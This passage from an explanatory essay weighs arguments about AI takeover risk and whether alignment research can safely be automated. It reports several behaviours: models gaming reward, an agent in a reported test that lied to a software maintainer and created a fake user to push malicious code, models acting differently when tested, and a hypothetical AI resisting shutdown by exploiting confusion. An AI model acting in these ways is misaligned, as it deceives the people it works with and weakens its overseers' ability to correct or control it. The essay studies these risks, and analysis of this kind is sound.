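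People could also switch the computers off, and an AI without a body would struggle to stop them. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AI systems would find some way to protect itself. That claim is plausible for systems spread across thousands of companies, but much less plausible for the first few dangerous ones, which would run in a small number of data centres. He also expects warning signs, but points out that revolutions often have them and still move quickly from calm to fighting. Grace thinks that if AI gains influence over decades, people will get a lot of practice controlling it.

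Grace's broadest objection is that the usual argument for an AI takeover would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can, yet they haven't taken over the world. Grace mentions one difference, which is that corporations are made up of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. A company run entirely by copies of one AI would lack that protection unless the AI could be relied on to refuse.

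Together, these objections make a sudden takeover by one human-level system unlikely. They are less reassuring about a later period in which AI does most of the world's mental work, because by then AI systems would have many of the advantages that Grace says they lack.

### Dangerous before it is helpful

A ceiling on judgment could also make the situation worse. If AI became superhuman at hacking and AI research while its judgment stalled, it might be able to do great harm before it could help people work out how to control it. People hope for this help because *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI do what people intend, may take more work than human researchers can finish in time.

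In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they test ideas with experiments and mathematics, which is harder but has worked well for centuries. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and experts often never agree.

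Research that makes AI more capable involves a lot of the first kind. Alignment research includes all three. A developer can measure how often a model lies in a set of tests, but has to judge whether good results mean a much more powerful model will be honest when it matters. Nobody can safely settle this by giving the powerful model a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. The AIs' mistakes would be systematic, and human reviewers would share the weaknesses that let those mistakes through. The paper also counts choosing research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and tests of research judgment have measured that skill least.

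Systematic errors can make a set of safety tests much less reliable than it appears. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests fail independently, it has a 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, chance of passing all five. If the tests share the same blind spot, that chance could be as high as 20%. A developer who wrongly assumed the tests were independent could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 600.

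Mistakes in safety research can also be harder to recover from. If a flawed idea for improving AI causes a training run to fail, the company loses some money and tries again. If a flawed safety assessment leads it to release a model that takes over, it may not get another chance. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that a company can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, while judgments of safety depend on people who may be wrong. On this view, safety research might never be as easy to automate as capabilities research, however much effort goes into it.

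Recent results show that AI can automate the measurable part of alignment research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception without making the model less capable. The best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it also worked in a separate test of the model's behaviour and on a model 4.5 times as large. But all of these tests are substitutes for what matters, which is how a far more capable system would behave if it could escape control.

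Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. He proposes using AI first for the kinds of safety research that experiments can check, including research on how to evaluate AI's work. Better evaluation methods could then make it safe to hand over more of the conceptual research to AI. Companies will also want to solve many of the same evaluation problems to automate biology or business planning, though perhaps not before AI research has sped up.

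He also expects any AI that could cause a loss of control to be able to do alignment research as well as top human experts can. If so, the difficulty is getting it to do that research honestly and recognising whether it has. His expectation is less likely to hold if an AI can take over mainly through checkable skills and by running in large numbers. Such a system could be an outstanding hacker and still be unable to tell a sound safety argument from a bad one.

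The uneven case therefore depends on which of two kinds of progress is faster. An AI with poor judgment would also be worse at planning a takeover, so a general limit on judgment would delay one somewhat. But the people responsible for a safety assessment need to be right about every weakness, because an attacker may need to find only one.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He puts the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview with Patel, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

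Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings, and his concern comes from how models are trained. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the worry that this method rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In September, when he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, Christiano had said that RL teaches models to get as much reward as possible. *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (凤凰网, 2026) reports his view that this could lead models to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done.

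This is overoptimisation with higher stakes, because a capable enough model might interfere with the people or computers that assign the score. Christiano's example is a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, it lied and created a fake user to argue on its behalf.

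The example is good evidence that an agent may deceive people who get in its way, and the agent didn't need superhuman persuasion to try. It is weaker evidence that AI would attempt a takeover, because the agent was pursuing a task someone had given it, and Grace argues that an AI with only short-term goals has little reason to seize control of the world. Christiano's argument also requires that training produce systems with broader goals, or systems whose surest way to get reward is to control it permanently.

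He also expects automated research to produce systems that are much better than people at almost everything, so evidence for a lasting ceiling on strategy or persuasion would be a reason to lower his estimate, but it wouldn't remove the risk. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he expects an AI resisting shutdown to recruit human allies and exploit confusion about who is responsible. A government trying to regain control might look as if it were abusing its power. Creating such doubt would probably take far less skill than winning people over to the AI's side.

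Christiano's probabilities are personal judgments, and there is no record of similar events to check them against. His case for acting early is easier to assess. He says models can recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so good test results may not show how they will behave later. He also thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, which would leave little time to respond. He would therefore stop training larger and smarter models now, until companies and governments have a way to slow down when they need to.
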